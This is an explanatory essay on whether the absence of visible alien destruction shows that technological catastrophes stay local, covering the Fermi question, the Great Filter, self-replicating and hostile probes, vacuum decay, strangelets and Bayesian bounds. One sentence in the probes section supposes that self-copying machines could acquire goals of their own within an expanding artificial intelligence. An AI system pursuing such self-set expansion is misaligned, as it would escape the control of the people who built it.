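# Does the absence of visible alien destruction show that one planet's technology endangers only itself?

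## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The Milky Way contains something like 100 billion stars. Many of them have planets and many are much older than the Sun, so if technological civilisations arise at all easily, some should have started millions or even billions of years before ours. Astronomers have found no sign of any. Some people reason that civilisations presumably invent dangerous things and that some presumably handle them badly. Since no wave of runaway machines has reached the Earth and no patch of sky looks devastated, they conclude that the damage must stay local, and that a planet that mishandles its inventions endangers only itself.

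The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of disaster. A *local catastrophe*, such as nuclear war, destroys a civilisation but does no harm beyond its own planetary system. A *spreading catastrophe* travels between stars and destroys or displaces life where it arrives. The usual example is a machine that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds and launches them towards other stars. People infer something about what technology can do from the absence of spreading catastrophes. Often they also infer something about how safe we are, without noticing that this is a second inference, and the clearest error in the reasoning.

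### The Fermi question

The argument rests on the Fermi question: why, in an old galaxy with many planets, do we see no sign of other civilisations? The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 but never published on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, examined letters about the lunch that three of Fermi's companions wrote in 1984. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. If York's memory is right, Fermi raised the possibility of short-lived civilisations at the very start of the discussion, and nobody at the lunch seems to have found the silence reassuring.

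Michael Hart went further in 1975, arguing that intelligent beings elsewhere would in time have colonised the whole galaxy, and concluding that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". He rejected four other kinds of explanation: that travel is infeasible, that the aliens choose not to come, that they have not had time, and that they came but we do not observe them now. In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced the colonists in the argument with self-replicating machines. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports Hart's estimate that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. Tipler allowed up to 300 million years with the rockets of the day. The difference hardly matters, because both times are short compared with the billions of years available.

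Gray has a good objection to Hart's argument, which is a *reductio ad absurdum*. Hart assumes that aliens exist, infers that they should be here, and rejects the assumption because they are not. But an argument of this form shows only that at least one of its assumptions is false, not which one. Hart also had to assume that interstellar travel is feasible, that the galaxy would fill quickly, that the Earth would be among the settled worlds, and that the settlement would last for many millions of years, and any of these could be the false assumption.

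### The inference in five steps

The argument about disasters has the same form, and it helps to write it out.

1. Other technological civilisations arose, early enough and near enough for the consequences of what they did to have reached us.
2. Some of them misused their technology or lost control of it.
3. If the damage from such failures could cross interstellar space, then by now it would have destroyed us, or we would see the regions it destroyed.
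4. It has not destroyed us, and we see no such region.
5. Therefore the damage does not cross interstellar space. It stays at home.

Hart started from much the same evidence, assumed that things can spread between stars, and concluded that there are no aliens. The argument about disasters instead assumes that aliens exist and concludes that the damage can't spread between stars. The evidence doesn't settle which conclusion is right. If step 3 is true, the observations in step 4 support only the conclusion that at least one earlier assumption is false. Perhaps no such civilisations arose, perhaps none of them failed in the relevant way, or perhaps the damage cannot travel.

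The "some" in step 2 can be a very small fraction. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends Hart's and Tipler's reasoning from one galaxy to the whole universe without assuming anything about what aliens want. The model covers any artificial "infection", meaning any self-propagating process that turns habitable space into space without observers. If such processes can begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, about one outbreak per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. A defender of the inference can therefore grant that nearly every civilisation behaves well and still expect outbreaks, provided that they are possible at all and that civilisations are not extraordinarily rare.

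### What could have reached us by now

An event happened "early enough and near enough" if it lies inside our *past light cone*, which is what physicists call the set of all places and times from which light could have reached us by now. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event outside the cone cannot have affected us yet. For example, we see the Sun as it was about eight minutes ago. If it had gone out five minutes ago, that would be outside the cone and the sky would still be bright. Similarly, if a civilisation 60,000 light years away lost control of its machines 50,000 years ago, we could not yet know about it or have been harmed by it.

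Damage usually travels more slowly than light, which shrinks the relevant region further. The *front* of a spreading catastrophe is its outer edge, and *v* is the speed of that edge. At a tenth of the speed of light, a front from the planet 60,000 light years away needs 600,000 years to get here. A *neighbour* is a technological civilisation that arose early enough and near enough for its spreading catastrophe to have reached us by now, and *N* is the number of neighbours. *N* could be zero even in a galaxy full of civilisations, if they all arose too late.

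The delay also separates two observations that step 4 treats as one: nothing has destroyed us (survival), and we see no destroyed region (silence). Suppose a front sets out from a star 10,000 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light. Its light arrives after 10,000 years and the front after 100,000, so people on Earth could see it coming for 90,000 years, if it left marks they could recognise. The warning shrinks to about a century at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and to nothing at the speed of light. Silence is therefore evidence against slow and conspicuous catastrophes. We have little evidence except survival against fast ones, or ones that leave the stars looking normal, and survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because only those a catastrophe has spared can report on it.

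### Alone, safe or protected

An exchange on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, shows how the argument is used in practice. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025), posted in June 2025, argued that a civilisation spread over many stars would eventually set off a catastrophe that could destroy all of it. Joseph_Chu replied the same day that, if the Earth's 4.5 billion years are typical, other civilisations have had some nine billion years to appear, while colonising a galaxy might take 100 million. By now they should have colonised the Milky Way or started one of the catastrophes in the post. Since we are still here, Chu saw three possibilities: we are alone in the galaxy, the risks are overblown, or benign aliens live nearby, leave the Earth alone and probably protect the galaxy from such catastrophes. Chu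 thought the third more likely but called this "wild speculation". That description is fair, but the structure of the argument is sound. If we are alone, step 1 is false. If the aliens are benign, either they do not fail in the way step 2 requires or somebody contains the failures. Only the second possibility, that the risks are overblown, would mean that the damage stays local for the reason the original inference gives.

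JordanStone answered that the evidence suggested we are alone, because aliens that had already emerged would have killed us, and so we could only find ourselves in a universe where none had. Chu objected that this would follow only if all aliens were dangerous. A week after the first comment, Chu gave a narrower version of the whole argument, in which most of these catastrophes would spread outwards like a bubble, no faster than light, leaving some regions untouched, and we probably live in one of them. Our survival would then rule out only nearby aliens that cause such catastrophes. This conclusion is hard to dispute because it is close to the observation that nothing lethal has reached us, but it does not show that the risks are overblown.

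We can choose among Chu's three possibilities by comparing their *likelihoods*. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of what was observed if that hypothesis is true. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) asks, "What do these hypotheses predict that I should observe?" MichaelStJules, another commenter in the thread under JordanStone's post, gave an example with two coins. One has heads on both sides, the other is fair, and you don't know which one you are tossing. Five heads in a row are certain with the two-headed coin and have a probability of 1 in 32 with the fair one, so if you first thought the two coins equally likely, you should now favour the two-headed coin by 32 to 1.

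We should expect to see an undamaged neighbourhood if we are alone, if damage cannot travel, or if benign aliens stand guard. All three possibilities give the observation a probability near one, so it cannot be used to rank them. Chu preferred benign aliens because he thought it improbable that we are the very first civilisation. Someone who considers the origin of life a freak event will instead conclude that we are alone, and observing more undamaged stars will not settle the disagreement.

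The coins also show that the inference works only if there have been neighbours, because each neighbour is, in effect, one toss. A long run of neighbours without a spreading catastrophe would be evidence that such catastrophes are rare or impossible. But if there have been no neighbours, the absence of catastrophe is not evidence of this, just as an untossed coin gives no evidence of how it tends to land.

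### Three conclusions, of which one does not follow

People persuaded by the argument tend to conclude that technology cannot do damage at a distance, that neighbours are no danger to us, and that our risk of destroying ourselves is small. To distinguish these three conclusions, let *q* be the chance that a technological civilisation causes a spreading catastrophe, and *L* the chance that a local catastrophe destroys it.

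The claim about damage at a distance is that q is small, and the absence of visible destruction is evidence for this to the extent that there were civilisations nearby. But a small q would not show that such damage is impossible. Physics might rule out every catastrophe that spreads, but q would also be small if nearly every civilisation took great care, or if nearly every civilisation wiped itself out before it could build anything that spreads.

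Whether neighbours endanger us depends on N and timing as well as q. If we have no neighbours, none can harm us, however destructive technology may be. An undamaged Earth is evidence only about fronts that would have arrived by now, so it doesn't rule out fronts that are still on their way.

Nothing in the argument supports the conclusion that our own risk is small, which would be a claim about L. Technology that endangers only Earth still endangers everyone on it. A local catastrophe, by definition, does no harm beyond its own planetary system, so Earth would be just as intact today if a thousand civilisations had destroyed themselves on planets elsewhere.

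The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on JordanStone's post, sketched a toy model in which a planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying civilisation on every planet in the galaxy. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, and for a different purpose. A civilisation that faced those odds and never left home would last about ten centuries on average, and only about one in 100,000 such civilisations would start a galaxy-wide catastrophe before destroying itself. If there were a thousand of them near us, the chance that none would harm the rest of the galaxy would still be about 99 per cent. We would almost certainly see no destruction, even though every one of those civilisations would almost certainly die. Extinction doesn't have to be violent, either. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes that intelligent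 species might die out through slow, benign depopulation, which would make L large while harming nobody elsewhere.

The silence can also count as evidence that L is large, which further weakens the reassuring reading. This argument rests on the *Great Filter*, the name *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) introduced for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to become a civilisation visible across space. Hanson listed nine steps: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosive expansion between the stars. As far as anyone can see, no civilisation in our past light cone (which Hanson set a million years back, to leave time for visible changes) has completed the last step. At least one of the steps must therefore be very improbable, and it could lie behind us or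 ahead of us.

No life seems to have spread visibly through space, so at least one step on the way to that stage is presumably improbable. Hanson concluded that the easier it was to reach our own stage, the bleaker our prospects, because the improbable step is then more likely to lie ahead of us. For the same reason, Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. Independent life there would suggest that the early steps are easy.

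This conflicts with the inference about disasters, which assumes that other civilisations got at least as far as we have. If many did and none became visible, a local catastrophe is one obvious explanation, though they may also have been unable or unwilling to travel. The silence is evidence about q only if there were many such civilisations, and on that same assumption it should make us more worried about L.

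Hanson considered the biological steps behind us the most likely place for most of the filter. But under one way of spreading the improbability over the whole path, he gave us about a one per cent chance of neither destroying ourselves soon nor permanently banning colonisation. Even if we are alone, we might not be safe. Bostrom points out that the filter could be both behind and ahead of us, so that intelligent life almost never arises and almost never survives for long once it has.

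## Which technological catastrophes could travel between stars

For q to be above zero, a civilisation must be able to set off something that reaches other stars. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, roughly 270,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Most of the disasters people worry about would never leave the atmosphere.

In 2015 the journalist George Dvorsky published a list on the website io9 of twelve ways humanity could destroy the entire solar system. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied with *The end of the worlds* on his blog at aleph.se. He asked which conceivable disasters reach far enough to threaten a civilisation that lives on several planets or around several stars, and very few do.

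### Disasters that stay at home

Nuclear war, engineered disease and climate collapse each affect one planet. The blast, fallout and smoke of a nuclear war stay near the ground or in the atmosphere, and climate collapse changes only that planet's atmosphere. A disease needs hosts, and there are none between the stars. JordanStone allows for an engineered plague that someone adapts to many species and releases across the galaxy, but ships would have to carry it.

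Sandberg thought that a civilisation on several planets would be largely immune to such disasters, because a self-sufficient settlement elsewhere could start again. The science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom Robin Hanson quotes on his blog Overcoming Bias, disagreed. He doubted that a settlement could maintain its machines and culture with fewer than several million people. If so, a war on the home planet could also kill the colonies that depend on it for supplies. That would make L larger, but anyone living around another star would still be unharmed.

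Doubling an explosion's lethal range takes four times the energy, because energy released in all directions spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. Sandberg gives the lethal range as r = √(E/4πe), where E is the energy released and e is the most energy per unit of area that a victim can survive. An accident that was just lethal at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about 70 billion times as much energy to be lethal at Proxima Centauri. Sandberg concludes that only something on the scale of a supernova could sterilise across interstellar distances.

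Aiming a weapon's energy at a ten-thousandth of the sky, instead of releasing it in all directions, makes its range a hundred times longer. The affected volume also becomes a hundred times larger, because it is proportional to the beam's share of the sky multiplied by the cube of the range. Sandberg wrote that a narrower beam affects a smaller volume, but this seems to be a slip. The damage still ends at a fixed distance. An artificial black hole might swallow a planet or a star and release a burst of energy, but it would not go on to consume the stars around it.

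A disaster can keep spreading only if it uses matter or energy from the places it reaches. Self-replicating probes would use rock and starlight, vacuum decay would use energy stored in empty space, and strange matter would use the nuclei of ordinary atoms.

### Self-replicating probes

Tipler took the idea of self-replicating machines from the mathematician John von Neumann. According to Centauri Dreams' *interstellar probes moving beyond bracewell* (2026), each probe in Tipler's version would also study the system it reached.

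Self-copying probes spread more slowly than they fly, because each generation has to stop and build the next. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) use as their conservative benchmark a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas for a probe that needed 500 years to copy itself. Suppose that such probes fly at a tenth of the speed of light between stars ten light years apart. Each step then takes 100 years of flight and 500 years of building, so the probes spread at a sixtieth of the speed of light. They would cross the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way in about six million years, which is between Hart's estimate of 650,000 years and Tipler's 300 million. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a range of 50 million to one billion years for slow ships to colonise the galactic disk.

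Their own proposal was far more ambitious. They asked what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy a probe could ever reach, and designed the project step by step using technology that known physics permits. The part of the probe that copies itself, which they call the replicator, weighs 30 grams. They based this figure partly on the acorn, which weighs one gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for more acorns.

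Most of each probe's mass would be the rocket that slows it down on arrival. A probe using nuclear fission and travelling at 50 per cent of the speed of light would weigh 35 tonnes at launch. One using fusion and travelling at 80 per cent would weigh 15 tonnes, and one using antimatter and travelling at 99 per cent would weigh 5 kilograms. Electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, so the probes would not need to carry fuel to accelerate. The power would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from material mined from Mercury. Taking Mercury apart would take only about 31 years, because each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next.

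In the fusion version, the swarm would launch two probes towards each of about 760 million galaxies. At the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it could collect the energy for this in six hours. Their estimate of 30 grams for the replicator may well be optimistic. Even with Freitas's 500-tonne design, which is about 17 million times as heavy, the launches would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output, still very little time on a cosmic scale. The larger uncertainty is whether anybody can build the machinery. The calculation assumes that people will learn to do whatever nature does and that machines can take over any task.

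Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they set out two billion years ago. If probes can cross the space between galaxies, our neighbours could include civilisations outside the Milky Way.

#### From exploration to destruction

In his answer to Sandberg, Stross described a hostile probe rather than one that only explores. He called the civilisation behind it "griefers", a word for players who spoil online games for everybody else. Cooper's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* sets out the scheme. Somebody builds a self-replicating probe. When it reaches a suitable system, it takes the planets apart and turns them into a swarm of computers that captures all of the star's light. The computers search nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen in planetary atmospheres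 and artificial radio signals. When they find any, they fire lasers powered by the entire star, with a range of hundreds of light years.

Cooper writes that the beam could destroy a planet like the Earth in less than an hour, which is right if "destroy" means killing everything on the surface. An hour of the Sun's output could boil the oceans hundreds of times, although pulling the planet apart would take about a week's output. Stross's main point was that one civilisation would need to do this only once. The probes would then spread and keep the galaxy free of interplanetary civilisations for as long as there were stars to power the lasers.

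What our survival shows depends heavily on what the probes look for. The Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, so machines that attack any living planet have had plenty of time to detect life here. Stross's version attacks planets with signs of technology, and the Earth has been sending out radio signals for little more than a century. A swarm 200 light years away would not have received any of them yet, so we could be well within range of such machines and still be unharmed.

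This kind of spread seems unlikely to start by accident. A machine that escaped from a factory and copied itself across a planet would usually have no way to leave it. Sandberg thought accidental replicators were unlikely to survive in space unless they started among machines that already travelled there, and he considered deliberate design the more serious problem. Self-copying machines could also acquire goals of their own, for example as part of an expanding artificial intelligence.

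#### What might stop the probes

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler by arguing that nobody would build such probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* summarises their reasoning that unchecked copying would consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw material, so any civilisation able to build the probes would see that doing so was suicidal. This is a reason to expect q to be small, but it depends on every such civilisation being prudent. One malicious civilisation, or one merely confident that it could limit the copying, would be enough to start the process.

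Defence might work better. One reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias pointed out that hostile probes copying themselves near an inhabited system would give off heat, and that the defenders could probably rebuild faster than the attackers could bring reinforcements across interstellar space. Flight is less promising. A civilisation that noticed the probes early might escape, since they travel slower than light, but Sandberg worried that small machines could always outrun the fleeing civilisation's larger ships.

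Hanson objected that Stross's arrangement would not last. Some of the hostile machines would sooner or later try growing rapidly inside a region they controlled, and once one group had succeeded, its rivals could do little to stop it. Hanson gave little weight to the possibility that the original designers had failed to include this strategy. If he is right, machines that kill while staying hidden tend to become visible colonisers, so the absence of visible colonisation is stronger evidence against them than it first appears.

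Self-replicating probes need no new physics, and the known obstacles to building them are engineering problems. Living things copy themselves, and human spacecraft have already left the region of the planets. But nobody has built a spacecraft that copies itself, and a machine that can rebuild its entire industrial base from an asteroid is far beyond any existing factory.

### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay would be a change in the fields that fill empty space. In modern physics, particles are small disturbances in these fields. The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has a particular strength everywhere, and this strength sits at a low point of the field's energy. There may be a lower point at a vastly greater strength. Our vacuum would then be *metastable*, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill, which stays there unless something pushes it over the rim.

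If a small region crossed the energy barrier, it would form a bubble of the lower-energy vacuum. The bubble would collapse unless it exceeded a critical size, above which the energy released inside it is more than the energy needed to extend its wall. It would then grow, converting all the space it reached to the same state.

#### Is our vacuum metastable?

Whether the vacuum is stable depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. The heavier it is, the more it lowers the energy of the Higgs field at high field strengths. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, gives a stable vacuum only if the top quark's mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. (A proton's mass is a little less than 1 GeV.) The usual average of the measurements is within about one standard deviation of this limit, while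 another determination is 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also places the measured values close to the boundary and says that nobody can yet rule out stability.

Both possibilities assume that the Standard Model holds at energies far beyond any experiment, and undiscovered particles could change the result. The relevant energies start near 10 billion GeV, about a million times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator.

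A metastable vacuum would not be an urgent problem. Quantum mechanics allows the Higgs field to tunnel through the barrier spontaneously, but this is extremely rare. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in a cube about three billion light years across. The exponent is uncertain by hundreds because the rate is so sensitive to λ, which measures how strongly the Higgs field acts on itself. The rate contains the factor e⁻ˢ, where S = 8π²/(3|λ|) is in the thousands, so changing λ by a tenth alters the rate by roughly a hundred powers of ten. *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) puts the expected lifetime of the universe at 10¹⁶¹ years, and at more than 10⁶⁵ years with 95 per cent confidence. The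 universe is now about 10¹⁰ years old.

#### Could a machine set it off?

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated what a machine would have to do to trigger the decay. The smallest bubble that grows contains about 500 joules, roughly what a 5-kilogram weight releases when it falls ten metres. That much energy is easy to supply, but it has to take the form of about a thousand Higgs particles overlapping in a region billions of times smaller than a proton.

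Smashing two particles together does not create a growing bubble of vacuum decay, however hard they collide. Two particles almost never turn into a thousand coordinated ones, and the chance falls exponentially with the number required. This suppression may not hold in every system. *Scattering and induced false vacuum decay in the two-dimensional quantum Ising model* (2025) describes simulations of a simple magnet-like model in which collisions could create a growing bubble once one of the model's parameters was large enough, though a two-dimensional magnet is weak evidence about the Higgs field.

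Strumia then looked for a way around the suppression and described two machines. In the first, at least four beams of electrons, all spinning the same way relative to their motion, converge on a single point. In the simulations, one stream produced a cloud of Higgs particles that settled down harmlessly, and a slightly stronger one produced a bubble that grew. The stronger stream used some 20 million electrons and about the energy in four or five litres of petrol, but each electron needed several million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. Strumia made many approximations, chose favourable conditions and found that modest errors could reverse the result. The second machine would need more than a thousand colliders, each firing Higgs particles at a common centre.

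Physicists disagree about whether any technology could cause a catastrophe that travels between stars. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates from 20 of the 105 specialists invited to give them. Their average estimate of the probability that our vacuum is metastable, and so could decay, was 45.6 per cent. Seven answered 10 per cent or less, seven answered 70 per cent or more, and six answered exactly 50. Several of those who answered 50 explained that they meant "unknowable".

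The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven respondents said there was no chance, and five put the probability at 90 per cent or more. The paper reports an average of 18.8 per cent, but the individual answers it describes imply an average of at least 25 per cent. Either average is a poor summary of such divided opinions. Many of the sceptics argued that anything a machine could do would already have happened naturally. The other side argued that a sufficiently determined civilisation could do whatever the laws of physics allow.

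Strumia's calculation weakens both arguments. As far as he could estimate, no natural process has ever brought a thousand particles together at the necessary energy, so this has not been tested in nature. But the machines he describes are so extreme that showing they are not forbidden is far from showing that anyone could build them. Black holes are another disputed trigger. *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025) relies on calculations in which very small black holes make decay much more likely, whereas Strumia concludes that decay would remain exponentially slow.

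#### What the front does

The wall of the bubble accelerates almost to the speed of light. *New physics beyond the standard model of particle physics and parallel universes* points out that if the wall moves at (1 − k) times the speed of light, light from the start of the disaster arrives before the wall by about k years for every light year travelled. If the wall were slower than light by one part in a billion, a bubble that started 10,000 light years away would give about five minutes' warning. The true difference in speed is probably far smaller.

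Hook and Huang (2019), in *Searches for other vacua I*, describe ordinary vacuum bubbles as "never directly observable". They propose an exception, in which unknown physics creates bubbles that can exist only inside dense matter and might leave visible traces around exploded stars. *The Signals of Doomsday I* considers whether a bubble wall moving slightly slower than light might produce particles that reach us before the wall does. Neither idea gives astronomers much hope of seeing an ordinary bubble from a safe distance.

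Nothing known would stop the bubble. Strumia speculates about holding one in place with intense beams, but once it had grown to about a tenth of the width of a proton, holding it would start to take more energy than it had released. The expansion of the universe does limit how far the bubble could spread, since some galaxies are receding so fast that nothing sent from here can ever reach them.

In 1980, Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia included gravity in the calculation and found that a region of negative vacuum energy, such as the inside of this bubble, would collapse on itself. Banks, in *Heretics of the False Vacuum*, re-examined their work and agreed that such a region generically ends in a "Big Crunch", although he took this as a sign that the usual picture of the decay may be inconsistent. If Coleman and De Luccia are right, the region behind the front would not last long enough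 for new forms of life to evolve under the new physics, and it would leave no ruins to study.

### Strange matter

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays quickly. Arnold Bodmer and, later, Edward Witten suggested that a dense mixture of all three might nevertheless be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Physicists call a small lump of this mixture a *strangelet*.

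If this is right, ordinary matter is metastable, and a strangelet could absorb a nucleus, convert it to strange matter, release energy and grow. In the disaster scenario, an accelerator makes a strangelet, which gathers atoms, sinks to the centre of the Earth and eventually consumes the planet.

Physicists examined this possibility before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 2000) lists four conditions for danger. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to matter, the collider would have to be able to make them, and their most stable form would have to carry a negative charge. Theory gives little support to the idea that the collider could make strangelets, because collisions between heavy nuclei are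 a poor way of producing them and the chance of making one falls steeply with its size.

The fourth condition is probably the greatest obstacle. A lump with equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks is electrically neutral. But strange quarks are heavier, so the lowest-energy lump contains slightly fewer of them. As *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) explains, this gives the lump a positive charge. Nuclei are also positive and would repel it, so the conversion would never start. A runaway would require stable negative strangelets, which Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, call theoretically unexpected. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) generally agrees but cites a paper that may be an exception.

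Even a converted planet would not obviously threaten other stars. JordanStone imagines new strangelets dispersing from it and converting one world after another, but does not explain what would eject them. A converted star is a more plausible source. Busza and colleagues expected its conversion to look like a supernova, and such an explosion might scatter strange debris. Debris from ordinary supernovae starts out at a few per cent of the speed of light and slows as it hits the surrounding gas. Strange matter would therefore probably spread slowly and unevenly, with no means of steering towards new targets. JordanStone guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance that the threat is physically possible. That seems high, since the disaster requires strangelets with the right charge and stability, as well as an efficient way of spreading.

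### Comparing the candidates

| Catastrophe | Speed between stars | Reach | What distant observers might see | Physical standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, engineered disease, climate collapse | Does not travel | One planet | Almost nothing | Nuclear weapons exist; the mechanisms need no new physics |
| Very large release of energy | Up to the speed of light | A fixed volume, longer if aimed | A flash or beam | Known physics; needs energies like a supernova's to sterilise interstellar space |
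| Self-replicating probes | Up to about 99% of the speed of light in flight; less for the front if they stop often | A galaxy, and possibly many galaxies | Dismantled planets and captured starlight, unless the probes stay few or hidden | No new physics; nobody has built one |
| Vacuum decay | Almost the speed of light | Everywhere the front can still catch up with | Practically nothing before it arrives | Metastability is unsettled; most surveyed specialists think no machine could trigger it |
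| Strange matter | Probably a few per cent of the speed of light, then slower | Unclear | A converted star might resemble a supernova | Speculative; needs stable negative strangelets, which theory does not expect |

The absence of visible destruction is not evidence about the disasters in the first row, because we would not expect to notice them. It is useful evidence against probes that consume whole planetary systems, provided that there were neighbours to launch them, but much weaker evidence against probes that lie dormant until they detect a radio signal. The evidence against strange matter would be a lack of unexplained stellar explosions, which is harder to establish than a lack of dismantled stars. Seeing no destruction provides almost no evidence about vacuum decay, so we have only our own survival to go on.

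The empty sky provides the most evidence about conspicuous probes, and known physics does not prevent these from doing damage across interstellar space. This makes it awkward to treat the empty sky as a sign that such damage is impossible, as the original inference does. If many civilisations had the chance to launch such probes and none did, the most likely explanations are caution, early extinction or the difficulty of the engineering.

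## How much the silence can show

If each neighbour is like one toss of a coin, how much the silence can show depends on how many neighbours there are. Ten harmless neighbours would be some evidence that spreading catastrophes are rare, and a thousand would be much better evidence.

We can estimate how much the silence can show by treating our survival as an ordinary trial, ignoring for now that only survivors can report the result.

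### From one neighbour to many

Each neighbour starts a spreading catastrophe with probability q, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − q. Suppose that what one neighbour does makes no difference to the chances of the others. Then the chance that neither of two neighbours starts a catastrophe is (1 − q) × (1 − q), and the chance that none of N neighbours does is (1 − q)^N.

When q is small, 1 − q is very close to e^(−q), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of silence is roughly e^(−Nq). Nq is the number of spreading catastrophes we should expect on average. If we expect 0.1 of them, the probability of silence is 90 per cent. It falls to 37 per cent if we expect one, 5 per cent if we expect three, and about 1 in 22,000 if we expect ten.

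A common statistical convention is to reject any value of q that would give the silence a probability below 5 per cent. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) uses the same threshold to reject models of alien radio broadcasts when a survey finds none. Setting (1 − q)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the upper bound:

q < 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Number of neighbours, N | Upper bound on q |
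|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For large N the bound is about 3/N, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent. With no neighbours, N = 0 and (1 − q)^0 equals 1 whatever q is, so we can't reject any value of q, even 1.

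The bound means only that, if q were higher, silence would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not give a 95 per cent probability that q lies below it, and it is not an estimate of q, which could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such a bound out of caution may give bad results in later calculations. The paper recommends including prior knowledge and working with the whole range of remaining uncertainty.

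This is the Bayesian approach, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the *prior*) and multiplies it by the likelihood of the evidence. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, give another reason to prefer it here, which is that methods that rely on imagined repetitions of an experiment fit badly with a silence we observe only once.

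### When nobody knows how many neighbours there were

Nobody knows N the way a surgeon knows how many operations she has performed. Serious estimates of N differ enormously, so we need to update our beliefs about N and q together.

Suppose, for simplicity, that either spreading catastrophes never happen (q = 0) or one civilisation in a hundred causes one (q = 0.01), and that we think the two equally likely. Suppose also that we have had either no neighbours (N = 0) or 1,000 (N = 1,000), again with equal odds. If our beliefs about q and N are independent, each of the four combinations starts with a probability of one quarter.

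| q | N | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 25% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 25% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 25% | 0.00004 | 0.001% |

The silence all but eliminates the last combination, under which the chance of silence was only 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The other three predicted silence equally well, so each now has a probability of about one third. The probability that q = 0.01 therefore falls only from one half to about one third, and the probability that we have had no neighbours rises from one half to about two thirds.

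This is a modest change. If we had known that there were 1,000 neighbours, the silence would have reduced the probability that q = 0.01 from one half to about 1 in 23,000. The silence is much weaker evidence than that because the neighbours may not have existed.

Different beliefs about N lead to very different conclusions. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure that we have had no neighbours ends up giving q = 0.01 a probability of about 47 per cent, barely below the original 50. Someone who starts with only a 10 per cent chance of no neighbours ends near 9 per cent. If *a* is the prior probability of having no neighbours, the final probability that q = 0.01 is almost exactly a/(1 + a). Increasing the possible number of neighbours from 1,000 to a million would make no noticeable difference, because the combination of 1,000 neighbours and q = 0.01 is already practically impossible. The remaining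 probability of q = 0.01 comes from the possibility that there were no neighbours.

The result would be different if our doubts about each neighbour were independent. Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, study what astronomers could learn from a survey of planets that finds no life. If each planet has a 50 per cent chance of not belonging in the sample, they count it as half an observation, so surveying twice as many planets makes up for the doubt. In the same way, 1,000 suspected neighbours, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being real, would be worth about 500 certain ones, and the bound on q would only rise from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. But the main doubt about N applies to all the neighbours together. If life almost never begins, practically none of them exist, and adding more suspected neighbours doesn't help.

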